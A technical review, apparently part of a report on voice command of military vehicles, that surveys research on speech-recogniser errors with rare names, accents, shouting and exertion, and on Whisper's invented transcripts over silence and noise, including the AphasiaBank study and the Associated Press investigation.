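Speech recognisers often miss rare words, even in clearly read audiobooks. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found that a recogniser called OWSM missed 1.5 per cent of common words but 32.9 per cent of words that occur less than about once in every three million. Two others, including a recent version of Whisper, missed just over 30 per cent of these rare words. For 54 per cent of all the words OWSM missed, at least one of the other two got the word right from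 the same recording, so the audio was often clear enough to recognise the word.

Planners can avoid some of these errors by using common words that sound different from one another for the names they choose, such as "Line Amber", but they cannot change the names of villages on the map.

Unfamiliar names are even harder to recognise when the speaker has an accent. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by the name of a San Francisco boulevard. Fifteen recognisers got an average of 44 per cent of the names wrong, even though the researchers accepted misspellings that sounded right. Accuracy was 64 per cent for speakers whose only primary language was English and 46 per cent for those whose primary language was not English, though the second group had only ten people. The 44 per cent average includes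 some very small models, but Whisper Large also got 27 per cent of the names wrong, with a WER of 14 per cent.

Like orders to a vehicle, these recordings are short sentences with one name in them, so they offer almost no context. Technical terms in longer speech have a similar problem. *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions in several accents, reports 35 errors in 117 uses of specialist words and 62 errors in 966 uses of grammatical words.

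Spelled-out letters offer as little context as the digits of a grid reference. Soniox's *Alphanumerics in speech recognition*, an explainer from a company that sells recognisers, adds that the spoken forms are short and easy to confuse. Three examples illustrate the sound-alike errors that result from names and letters:

| Spoken | Transcript | Origin of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Keppel Control | Capital control | Lall and Liu's recordings |
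| Berthing at Brani | Birding at brownie | Lall and Liu's recordings |
| Grid D four | Grid B four | Constructed |

A person or program can detect that the first two transcripts make no sense in a harbour. The third is more dangerous because grid B four may well exist. Saying "Delta" and "Bravo" instead of "D" and "B" removes most of the similarity in sound, provided operators keep using the NATO alphabet under pressure.

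Call signs remain difficult even for recognisers trained on radio speech. *ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Whisper adapted to air traffic control. Its word error rate was 14.85 per cent on one collection of real recordings and 20.02 per cent on another. The remaining errors often involved long call signs and place names, which military orders also depend on.

### Shouting, exertion and fear

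Shouting makes the voice louder and higher. It also shifts the resonances of the vocal tract, which distinguish one vowel from another. *Modeling and Analyzing the Vocal Tract under Normal and Stressful Talking Conditions* (2017) links large shifts to worse performance, although the task was to identify speakers, not words.

In *Acoustical Analysis of Speech Under Physical Stress in Relation to Physical Activities* (2021), people who exercised spoke syllables faster and paused for more of the time. During a running test, the two changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall speaking rate did not rise noticeably. A breathless order may therefore come in quick bursts separated by gaps, and long gaps also raise the risk of invented text.

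In *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) measured how shouting and emotion affect recognisers. They had 98 professional actors say and shout nonsense phrases, such as "hungry action hippos fruit", into smartphones at home while acting out different emotions. In *Investigation on the Robustness of Acoustic Foundation Models on Post Exercise Speech*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared nine recognisers on speech at rest and after exercise.

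| Change in the voice | Recogniser | WER, calm or resting | WER, changed voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting | Whisper turbo | 23.29% | 37.39% |
| Acted fear | Whisper turbo | 22.31% | 34.06% |
| After exercise | Wav2Vec2-Large | 10.57% | 18.03% |
| After exercise | FunASR | 12.29% | 14.57% |
| After exercise | Whisper large-v3 | 21.28% | 22.57% |

The shouting result is more convincing because the actors used the same phrases in every condition, so the wording cannot explain the difference. Overloaded microphones may account for some of it. Acted fear is probably not much like real fear, and the phones were sometimes across the room or behind a wall, so these effects could be much larger or smaller for a soldier wearing a headset.

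The exercise comparison is less controlled, because the resting recordings came from 11 people reading aloud, while those made after exercise came from 64 people and included free speech. The effects of accent and exertion may also add up. After exercise, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.07 per cent for fluent English speakers and 49.47 per cent for non-fluent ones, though the second figure is based on only 34 recordings.

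The effect of fast speech is harder to assess. Studies of air traffic control often attribute errors to it, but controllers also use special vocabulary over noisy radios, and an overall error rate does not show how much each factor contributes.

### The Southeast Asian air traffic control study

The most relevant test of regional training comes from Singapore's air force. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025) had military use in mind, including the need for the system to run on small computers. They took recordings of controllers and pilots with Southeast Asian accents from an internal archive and filtered them to reduce background noise. They used 70 per cent of the data (37 hours) for training, 15 per cent for choosing the best version and 15 per cent for the final test.

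The researchers also tried adding simulated radio faults to the training recordings. They filtered out low frequencies, high frequencies or both, as a radio receiver does, and used a distortion function to flatten the loudest parts of the sound. It is unclear whether this helped, because the best version of Whisper Small was trained with these faults but the best version of the larger Whisper Large v3 Turbo was trained without them.

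The table gives word error rates for Whisper Small on the Singapore recordings and two outside collections. ATCO2 contains real radio traffic from several airports, and ATCOSIM contains simulated traffic with German, Swiss and French accents.

| Version of Whisper Small | Singapore recordings | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 122.55% | 96.41% | 91.06% |
| Fine-tuned on the Singapore recordings | 9.82% | 57.35% | 51.11% |
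| Fine-tuned on ATCO2 | 70.39% | 42.52% | 54.32% |

An error rate above 100 per cent means that the errors, including inserted words, outnumber the words spoken. The large fall from 122.55 to 9.82 per cent cannot be attributed to learning the accent alone, because the recogniser also learned local place names, standard phrases, the sound of the radio and probably the transcripts' format for numbers.

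Even at 9.82 per cent, many nine-word orders would contain an error. The paper also does not say whether the same voices appear in the training and test recordings. If they do, a newly arrived controller could get worse results.

After fine-tuning on good local recordings, Whisper Small had a lower WER than the larger Turbo model, which scored 11.76 per cent. It also needs about 2 gigabytes of memory instead of 6, which is encouraging for portable equipment.

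The gain was much smaller for other accents. The Singapore version did better than the original on both outside collections, but it still made more than one error for every two words. The version trained on ATCO2 did even worse on the Singapore recordings. The collections also differ in vocabulary and sound quality, so the table does not show how much of the failure comes from accent. Some learning seems to carry over, since the Singapore version slightly outperformed the ATCO2 version on ATCOSIM, which was new to both.

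Fine-tuning can also make a recogniser less accurate. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned nine recognisers on speech recorded after exercise, and several improved greatly. One recogniser's error rate fell from 45.45 to 22.94 per cent. But the error rate rose from 22.57 to 27.19 per cent for Whisper large-v3, and from 27.48 to 58.11 per cent for the small Whisper Base. They had only about four and a half hours of recordings, which may be part of the reason.

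### Lists of expected words

The software that controls a group of vehicles already has their call signs and the names on the map. Contextual biasing takes a list of these words and raises their scores in the recogniser. In the earlier example, multiplying the score of each listed word by 100 raises "Brani" from 0.5 to 50, against 2 for the alternative, so the recogniser writes "Brani".

The same bonus can also put a name into an order that did not contain it. If someone says "brownie", the sound might fit "brownie" at 0.9 and "Brani" at 0.3. The scores are then 18 and 30, so the recogniser writes "Brani". A more likely case is an operator on a shared channel addressing Bravo ten, which belongs to another unit. If the list contains only Bravo two, a strong bonus could make the recogniser write "Bravo two", turning the message into an order for the wrong vehicle.

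Air traffic control systems can shorten the list by working out which call signs to expect. Li and colleagues describe several earlier systems that do this using radar, flight plans, or the identity and position signals that aircraft broadcast. A military system could likewise list only the vehicles currently assigned to an operator, as long as the list is updated whenever a vehicle is reassigned.

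Speech recognisers still make many errors when given a perfect list of the unfamiliar words to expect. Zhou and colleagues put all 29 street names in the prompt for the models that accept one, and average accuracy was still only 76 per cent. A prompt is a fairly weak form of biasing, but stronger forms have limits too. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) gave a recogniser exactly the rare words that each recording contained. It still got 94 of 1,360 words wrong in at least two recordings each. The paper's explanation is that some words are not pronounced as their spelling suggests.

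Another option is to correct the transcript afterwards by replacing each unknown word with the closest name on the list. This works only if the recogniser has written something in place of the name. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of British accents and financial voice assistants, the name of a common retailer was transcribed correctly in 56.3 per cent of 2,703 utterances. The transcripts contained 197 different versions of the name, and a matching program could perhaps repair many of them, but in 24.4 per cent of the utterances the name was missing from the transcript entirely.

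Training on the names themselves may help more. Zhou and colleagues had a speech synthesiser speak sentences in 16 languages other than English, each containing a San Francisco street name, and extracted the names as clips. This produced a range of foreign pronunciations without recording anyone. Training on fewer than 1,000 of these clips more than doubled Whisper Base's accuracy for speakers whose primary language was not English. However, when the clips contained street names other than those tested, overall accuracy rose only from about 40 to 46 per cent. A unit that moves to a new area would therefore have to repeat the training with names from the new map, though synthetic speech makes that fairly easy.

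### New operators and partner forces

Developers can also adapt a recogniser to one person by training it on recordings of their speech. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes this for a Czech speaker with a severe speech impairment. The speaker reported that the system now understood "essentially most of the time" but still failed on the names of rockets and space shuttles. The error rate also remained high. Most soldiers would be much easier to transcribe, so this case is a poor guide to how accurate a system adapted to a soldier's voice could be, but it suggests that adapting a recogniser to a voice does not enable it to recognise new names.

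A drawback of enrolment in combat is that if the operator is wounded, the replacement may have no recordings in the system. Recordings made in a quiet room may also poorly represent how the same person sounds when shouting, so enrolment should probably include loud and breathless speech.

The same problem would arise on a larger scale if allied soldiers with different accents and place names borrowed a system tuned to one country. The Singapore results give a rough idea of what could happen. Adding recordings of their speech to the training data later may not solve the problem without side effects. Wee and colleagues cite an earlier Airbus project in which training on Chinese-accented speech raised the error rate for accents the recogniser had already learned.

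Training on both forces' recordings together should reduce that risk, but security rules can make military recordings hard to share. The general recogniser is a poor fallback, given its error rates on all three collections. Typing or touch, which the Orchestrator challenge also allows, would be safer for an operator whose voice is new to the system until someone has tested the recogniser on that person's speech.

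## Why recognisers write words nobody said

Besides mishearing words, some recognisers write text when nobody has spoken, or add sentences to what a speaker did say. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, lists transcripts "entirely unrelated to the actual audio" among its remaining errors. Larger versions of Whisper confused fewer similar-sounding words, but errors of this kind were more persistent.

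### How Whisper writes a transcript

Whisper has an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the text. It always works on a 30-second window, so if an order lasts four seconds, the program fills the other 26 with silence. It then measures the strength of the sound in a range of frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, or 3,000 times per window. The encoder turns these 3,000 sets of measurements into 1,500 lists of numbers, each describing one moment of sound and its surroundings.

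The decoder writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, based on the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the audio, y₁ to y_T are the tokens, and y_T is a marker that ends the transcript. In greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, the program picks the most probable token at each step and stops when it picks the end marker.

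When speech is clear, the sound almost completely determines the next token. After "hold at Line", the recogniser might give a clearly spoken "Amber" a probability of 0.98, even if the phrase is rare in civilian text. If the audio window contains only noise, the sound provides no evidence for any particular word, so the probabilities mostly reflect what text tended to come next in the training data.

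The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so one token is always the most probable, however weak the evidence. The transcript is empty only if the end marker is the most probable token at the first step. The made-up numbers in this table show how another token can rank above it on a noisy channel.

| Text so far | Most probable next token | Its probability | Probability of the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
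| Nothing | Thank | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Thank | you | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Thank you | End marker | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The whole transcript "Thank you" has a probability of about 0.20 (0.30 × 0.95 × 0.70), lower than the 0.25 for an empty transcript. Greedy decoding still produces it, because it fixes the first word without comparing the probabilities of whole transcripts. The noise has little effect on the second word, since "you" so often follows "thank".

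### The built-in check for silence

Whisper also calculates a probability that the window contains no speech. Radford and colleagues found this number unreliable by itself, so the standard program discards the text only if the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 and the average natural logarithm of the token probabilities is below −1. An average that low means that the decoder was unsure of its words. In the example above, the average is about −0.54, so the program would keep "Thank you" even if the no-speech probability were 0.9.

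*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that invented transcripts often get past both conditions, with high confidence in the words and a low no-speech probability. One reason may be that the two numbers are not independent. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) points out that the same decoder writes the text and supplies the evidence for rejecting it. In that paper's examples, Whisper transcribed an idling engine as "so" and a jackhammer as "thank you".

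The internal values of Whisper's decoder seem to distinguish speech from other sounds, even when Whisper turns those sounds into text. For *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on these values for 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. Classifiers using layers 10 to 28 separated the two groups perfectly. That score may overstate how well they detect speech, because the speech and the other sounds came from different collections, and differences in recording could have helped.

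Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Calm-Whisper* that the decoder is responsible. They switched off three of its 20 attention heads, the components that relate each token to the ones before it. The share of city sounds that produced text fell from 99.97 to 24.10 per cent. The word error rate on clean audiobooks rose from 2.12 to 3.57 per cent, so those heads also help transcribe real speech.

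A recogniser can also replace a spoken word with a likelier one that sounds similar. Glazer and colleagues generated 700 sentences, each containing an unlikely word that sounded like a likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper made this kind of error in 153 of them. The researchers traced part of the bias towards likely words to the encoder, so the division between an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that predicts words is only approximate.

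### Sign-offs, loops and carried-over text

OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio, with whatever transcripts came with it. Radford and colleagues removed many bad transcripts, but their inspection had found captions that covered only part of the speech or matched a different moment in the audio. They also trained the model on some segments without speech. Aparin and colleagues suggest that silence, noise or music in this data may have been paired with arbitrary text.

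Captions from online videos are an obvious source of invented words. A caption file may contain "Thanks for watching" or a subtitler's credit over the closing music, when nobody is talking. A decoder trained on enough of these files will give sign-offs a high probability whenever speech stops. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the training recordings, but an error that the developers fixed before release supports this explanation. Early versions of the recogniser added speakers' names, almost always the wrong ones, because many training transcripts included names that the audio did not reveal.

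Output can loop for a related reason. The decoder uses its own earlier text to predict what comes next, and once a phrase has appeared two or three times, another repetition is often the most probable continuation. If the audio provides little evidence against it, the loop can continue until the program reaches its length limit. Glazer and colleagues traced loops to particular interactions between the encoder and decoder, so the earlier text is probably not the only cause.

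Whisper's standard program tests for loops by compressing the text, since repeated text compresses unusually well. If the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, the program transcribes the audio again, choosing tokens with some randomness. The test can miss a short loop, such as an order written twice.

An invented phrase can also affect the next window. For recordings longer than 30 seconds, the program can give the decoder the text of the previous window, which adds that text to the conditions in every term of the formula. This context can help with an unclear name, but if the previous text is "Thanks for watching", another sign-off becomes more likely. The program withholds earlier text if it needed a lot of randomness to produce it, but it still passes on an invented phrase that the decoder produced with high confidence.

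In Radford and colleagues' tests on seven collections, adding this context lowered the average word error rate from 10.2 to 10.0 per cent, but on one collection the rate rose from 4.61 to 6.16 per cent. For short orders the benefit is probably too small to justify the risk, which a designer can avoid by giving the recogniser no earlier text at the start of each transmission.

### Tests on sounds without speech

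*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of this behaviour. The researchers ran Whisper large-v3, set to English and greedy decoding, on 301,317 recordings without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and the rest from three other sound collections. The researchers used the collections' labels to remove speech, singing and other voices, and left out music because they could not be sure which songs had vocals. They added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise at various lengths and volumes.

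Whisper wrote text for 121,378 recordings, or 40.3 per cent. This excludes transcripts that contained only punctuation or symbols. About 9 per cent of the inventions involved loops. The same phrases came up again and again:

| Phrase | Share of all inventions |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| okay | 0.94% |
| I'm not sure what I'm doing here | 0.54% |
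| subtitles by the Amara.org community | 0.46% |

The ten most common phrases accounted for about half of all inventions, so a list of known phrases would catch many of them, but the rest varied widely. Whisper produced 41,231 different texts, and all but 1,270 appeared only once. Those one-off texts accounted for about a third of the inventions.

The kind of sound made a modest difference. Among ten-second AudioSet clips, the rate ranged from 31.4 per cent for background and environmental sounds to 48.9 per cent for sounds with an ambiguous source. Animal noises caused the most loops, probably because a dog's repeated barking resembles a repeated word.

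The length of the sound mattered more. The researchers cut 200 of the sounds, or joined copies together, to make clips of set lengths. In a separate experiment, they added sounds of the same lengths before, after or on both sides of 80 short speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed perfectly.

| Length of the sound | Sound alone: clips that produced text | Sound added to speech: transcripts with a detected invention |
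|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 44.5% |

Among clips without speech, very short and very long ones produced invented text most often. At both extremes, the 30 most common stock phrases made up about 84 per cent of inventions. The same sound usually produced different text when its length changed, so the phrase does not depend on the sound alone. The exact rates are less dependable than the pattern, because ordinary ten-second clips in the comparison of sound types produced text three or four times as often as the ten-second clips in this test.

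When the recording contained speech, adding one second of sound had almost no effect, while adding 30 seconds affected nearly half the transcripts. The rate rose noticeably once the recording exceeded 30 seconds and Whisper had to process a second window. Adding noise under the speech as well made little further difference, but the speech had about eight times the power of the noise, a far higher ratio than is possible in many vehicles.

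These figures for speech are probably too low. The researchers counted only loops and phrases on a list, from which they had removed expressions common in ordinary English. The list therefore left out "Thank you", the most frequent invention. They detected inventions in transcripts of silence nearly as often as in transcripts of sound (17.1 per cent against 21.1 per cent). Stock phrases were more common with silence than with sound, and loops were less common.

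In the researchers' test, widening the search from one candidate transcript to three increased detected inventions from 19.5 to 28.0 per cent. The paper does not explain the increase. In the made-up example above, a wider search would let the program find the more probable empty transcript, but the example leaves out much of what the real program does.

### Why published rates disagree

Published rates of Whisper large-v3 producing text from non-speech sound range from about 40 to nearly 100 per cent, partly because studies count different things. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) applied two counts to transcripts of the same 42 clips of room noise, and found words in 61.9 per cent of them and some output, even if only a full stop, in all of them.

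*Less is More* (2024), a paper on Nvidia's recogniser Canary, counts invented characters per minute, so long inventions count more than short ones. It used 48 hours of noise and music, including some vocals. The table gives results for the same version of Whisper throughout.

| What counts | Test sounds | Whisper large-v3 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any output at all | 8,732 city sounds | 99.97% of clips | Wang and colleagues |
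| Any output left after the no-speech threshold | The same city sounds | 76.08% of clips | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| Clips that pass Whisper's two-part silence check | 26,963 mixed sounds | 86.88% of clips | Aparin and colleagues |
| Output with letters or numbers | 301,317 mixed sounds | 40.3% of clips | Barański and colleagues |
| Characters per minute | 48 hours of noise and music | 114.8 | *Less is More* |

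Punctuation explains only some of the gap between the first and fourth rows. In Wang and colleagues' test, the recogniser transcribed 55.2 per cent of clips as the single word "so", which Barański and colleagues would also have counted. The city sounds last four seconds at most, and short clips seem to produce more text. The two teams also used different software, and perhaps only one version applied the silence check.

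None of these measures works well when invented text is mixed in with real speech. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024) instead counts runs of several wrong or added words per hour of audio. This can catch an invented sentence in the middle of a conversation, but it also counts spoken phrases that the recogniser got wrong.

For a vehicle, the most useful measure would be how many invented transcripts per hour the next program accepts as orders, because a single invented "return to base" could end a mission, while a hundred invented transcripts of "so" would only be a nuisance. None of the five studies in the table measures this.

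### Recognisers of other types

Two other common designs move through the sound in small steps and can output a blank at any step. In the first, called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), the recogniser outputs one symbol per step, then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks. The sequence h, h, blank, o, l, l, d becomes "hold", and a row of blanks produces no text. Basic CTC does not use the text it has already written to choose the next symbol, so writing "thank" does not make "you" more likely.

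The second design, a transducer, also steps through the sound and can output blanks, but it has a small extra network, the predictor, that takes the text so far as input. A transducer therefore depends on earlier text, though less than Whisper's decoder, which invents words because of this dependence.

*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested one Nvidia recogniser of each type on 10,058 recordings that included phone compression, distant microphones, echo, gaps filled with noise, and accents. A simple rule flagged transcripts that diverged sharply from the correct text, usually because they shared no four-word sequence with it. A language model then judged whether each flagged transcript was fluent and substantially off-topic.

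| Recogniser | Flagged transcripts | Judged to be fluent inventions |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | 185 | 1 |
| Transducer | 116 | 8 |

Most of the flagged transcripts were ordinary errors in short sentences. The rule also missed some inventions. In a sample of 700 unflagged transcripts, the judge found two more from the transducer and none from the CTC recogniser. Scaling up that sample gives roughly 36 inventions for the transducer, or one in 280 recordings. The CTC recogniser probably had fewer, but the sample is too small to rule out a similar rate.

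In one case, a speaker described things about birds "that still look like a dinosaur", and the transducer wrote "that look like a diamond sword". This is closer to severe mishearing than to writing "Thanks for watching" when nobody is speaking, and it shows how much the classification of an error depends on where the judge draws the line between mishearing and invention.

The researchers also damaged the recognisers by skipping one encoder block at a time. Skipping a middle block raised the word error rate by only 1 to 7 percentage points. Skipping the last block made the output useless but did not produce fluent inventions. The CTC recogniser mostly wrote fragments such as "yeah qra lack deonateed", and the transducer got stuck in loops. The judge found no fluent invention in any of the 354 transcripts from these and related experiments, although that total includes mild damage that left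 the output mostly intact.

Failing to follow the audio therefore does not seem to be enough to make a recogniser produce a believable sentence. It also needs a component that can write fluent text with little help from the audio, and Whisper's decoder can do this much better than a transducer's predictor. The point about Whisper is an inference, since Sayed and colleagues did not test a recogniser like it.

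Wang and colleagues compared two designs on the same city sounds. A CTC recogniser produced text for 13.52 per cent of them, against 99.97 per cent for Whisper. But the two had learned from different recordings, so design may not explain the whole difference. Canary has an encoder and decoder like Whisper's but was trained on much less data. Before its developers added training on noise, it wrote 95.61 invented characters per minute, only 17 per cent fewer than Whisper. This is some evidence that the design contributes to invented text, though it is only one comparison.

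Transducers look worse in a study of real conversation. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check seven recognisers' transcripts of company earnings calls and mark every word with no counterpart in the audio. Parakeet, a transducer from Nvidia, invented words in 33.7 per cent of its transcripts, compared with 23.8 per cent for Whisper large-v3. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the researchers chose 3,611 clips on which the recognisers disagreed. They also counted single stray words, and ten short phrases made up 83 per cent of Parakeet's inventions. A language model still rated more than a quarter of Parakeet's inventions as severe.

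All seven recognisers had thirteen invented words and phrases in common, including "okay", "yeah" and "thank you", and six of them also invented "yes". A second recogniser may therefore be less useful as a check than it seems, because it could invent the same short word as the first.

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, compared about 20 models on speech from many settings, with a language model classifying the errors. Two models with an encoder and no separate text decoder, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, tended to have the lowest share of inventions among their errors. The advantage was inconsistent on simulated air traffic control speech:

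| Model | Design | Recordings with an invention |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | Encoder only | 11.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder and decoder | 17.6% |
| Wav2Vec2 | Encoder only | 19.6% |
| Whisper tiny | Encoder and decoder | 63.9% |

The last row should concern anyone fitting a recogniser into a drone, because the smallest Whisper invented text in more than three times as many recordings as the large one. The order can reverse on pure noise. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that, even after the no-speech threshold was applied, Whisper small produced text for 12.33 per cent of city sounds and large-v3 for 76.08 per cent. A buyer would have to test the exact version on both speech and noise.

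An encoder-only model can be less accurate. On recordings of meetings, HuBERT had a word error rate of 44.4 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for Whisper large-v3. For orders from a short fixed list, I still expect an encoder-only model to be the better choice, because a garbled transcript is easier to reject than a fluent but wrong one.

### What this means for push-to-talk radio

No public test appears to cover invented text on a military push-to-talk channel. What follows is inference from the civilian experiments.

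A stuck transmit button is probably the worst case. The radio then sends engine noise for minutes, and a recogniser like Whisper processes it in consecutive 30-second windows. If each of the 20 windows in ten minutes had a 40 per cent chance of producing text, the transcript would contain about eight invented passages. Steady noise from one engine could produce far more or far fewer, because the windows would be similar to one another.

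A keyed channel with nobody speaking is more common, as when an operator presses the button, hesitates for a second and lets go. In Barański and colleagues' test, one-second sounds produced text about half the time, and the text was mostly stock phrases. A conventional speech vocoder could worsen this, because it may make engine noise sound more like speech. Nobody seems to have measured whether it increases invented text.

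Noise between phrases should be less dangerous if transmissions stay short. Adding one second of sound to speech had almost no effect, but when the researchers added ten seconds, they detected invented text in about 12 per cent of transcripts. They put the sound only before and after the speech, so the effect of a long pause in the middle of an order is unknown. The risk probably rises if the software joins several transmissions into one recording, because the total can exceed 30 seconds.

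Invented text can also replace an order. In Atwany and colleagues' test, Whisper large-v3 transcribed "ripped ocean jumper", a phrase from Tuttösí and colleagues' recordings of shouted and emotional speech, as "Thank you." An operator whose order was replaced like this would at least see that the vehicle had not moved.

Most stock phrases match no order, so a vehicle should ignore them. "Okay" and "yes" are exceptions if the system is waiting for spoken confirmation, because an invented "yes" could approve an order the operator was about to cancel. Loops are a problem for relative orders. If the recogniser writes "climb ten metres" three times, a drone could climb 30 metres, whereas repeating "hold at Line Amber" changes nothing.

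Fine-tuning a recogniser on military radio could make invented phrases rarer but more dangerous. If these phrases come from the training text, a recogniser trained on thousands of orders may fill a noisy stretch of audio with a call sign and an action instead of a sign-off from a video. Listing expected call signs in the prompt could also push it towards inventing orders.

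## Reported cases of invented transcripts

Recognisers also invent text when people are speaking normally. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran the first large outside test of this, using the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered online in spring 2023. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewers asked people to talk about their lives, retell a fairy tale or describe a series of pictures.

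### The AphasiaBank study

The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging ten seconds. They sent every segment to Whisper twice, between five days and a month apart. Software then picked out the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the person said.

This method relies on invented text changing from one run to the next while the transcript of real speech stays much the same. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first run added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The second run instead added text about dipping two or three sticks in egg wash.

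Manual review confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. Whisper invented text in both runs for 125 of these segments and in only one run for the other 62, so 312 of the 26,280 transcripts, or 1.2 per cent, contained invented text. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any invention that was identical in both runs.

The researchers classed 38 per cent of the faulty transcripts as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19 per cent, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13 per cent, and "false authority", such as web links or thanks to viewers, in 8 per cent. These categories suit medical or court records better than orders to a vehicle, because they cover "Thanks for watching" but probably not an invented sentence about turning north.

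The position of the invented text in the transcript may matter more for orders. Whisper usually got the real sentence nearly right and then added to it. One speaker said that a firefighter or some other rescuer might be coming, and Whisper added a remark about "at least one worker who sustained critical shock". In a battlefield radio report, the same addition would create a false casualty report. An operator who glanced only at the start of such a transcript would see the correct words and could miss the invented ones.

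Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent from the control group. The gap was slightly wider (1.8 against 1.1 per cent) when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and background. They suspected that pauses were the cause, since these took up 41 per cent of the recordings from people with aphasia and 15 per cent of the others. Their statistical model implies that a difference of that size raises the odds of an invention by about 28 per cent.

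Pauses are a poor predictor of which recordings will produce invented text. Among speakers with aphasia, pauses made up 42.4 per cent of the segments with inventions and 40.6 per cent of those without. A soldier gasping for breath also pauses, but the study gives little reason to think that pauses alone would make inventions much more common.

### Other services and later versions

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison was unfair to Whisper because they had chosen those segments for Whisper's failures. A service that invented text only in other segments would also have shown no inventions in this test. In *HALAS*, the 2026 study of company earnings calls, all seven recognisers invented words,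 which makes it hard to sustain the conclusion that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

In December 2023 Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced invented text. Chance cannot explain so large a fall, since two-thirds of the segments had failed in both earlier runs. The researchers attributed it to updates in late November. They also retested 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new invention. A sample that small is consistent with a rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2 per cent, so the overall rate after the updates is unknown.

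*Whisper*, Hugging Face's published description of the large-v3 version, reports that this version makes 10 to 20 per cent fewer errors than its predecessor, but warns that the output may still include text nobody spoke. Large-v3 was trained partly on 4 million hours of audio that its predecessor had transcribed, so it may also have learned some of the text its predecessor invented.

### The Associated Press investigation

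The problem reached a wider public in October 2024 through an Associated Press investigation, Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen software engineers, developers and academic researchers, three of whom gave figures:

| Who | What they had transcribed | Where they found inventions |
|---|---|---|
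| A researcher at the University of Michigan | Public meetings | 8 of every 10 transcripts inspected |
| A machine learning engineer | More than 100 hours of audio | About half |
| A developer | 26,000 recordings | Nearly every transcript |

Much of the difference between these figures and the 1.2 per cent rate could come from the length of the recordings. If each ten-second segment had a 1.2 per cent chance of containing an invention, independently of the others, a ten-minute recording would contain at least one about 52 per cent of the time, and an hour-long meeting about 99 per cent. Nobody published the method behind the three figures, so they are best read as experienced users' impressions. The investigation is not fully independent of the AphasiaBank study, because Schellmann is an author of both.

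A spoken order is much closer in length to an AphasiaBank segment than to a public meeting. If 1.2 per cent of transcripts contained invented text, a unit that gave 500 orders a day would get about six of them a day. The real number could be far higher or lower, since the AphasiaBank interviews had no engine noise or radio link and the 2023 version of Whisper is out of date.

The investigation mainly concerned hospitals. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a tool from the company Nabla, which fine-tuned Whisper on medical language to transcribe and summarise consultations. Nabla estimated that the tool had handled 7 million visits. The company knew that Whisper could invent text, said it was working on the problem, and required clinicians to edit and approve each note.

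Nabla's tool also erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so clinicians could check the note only against their memory. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann that taking away the ground truth makes it impossible to catch errors.

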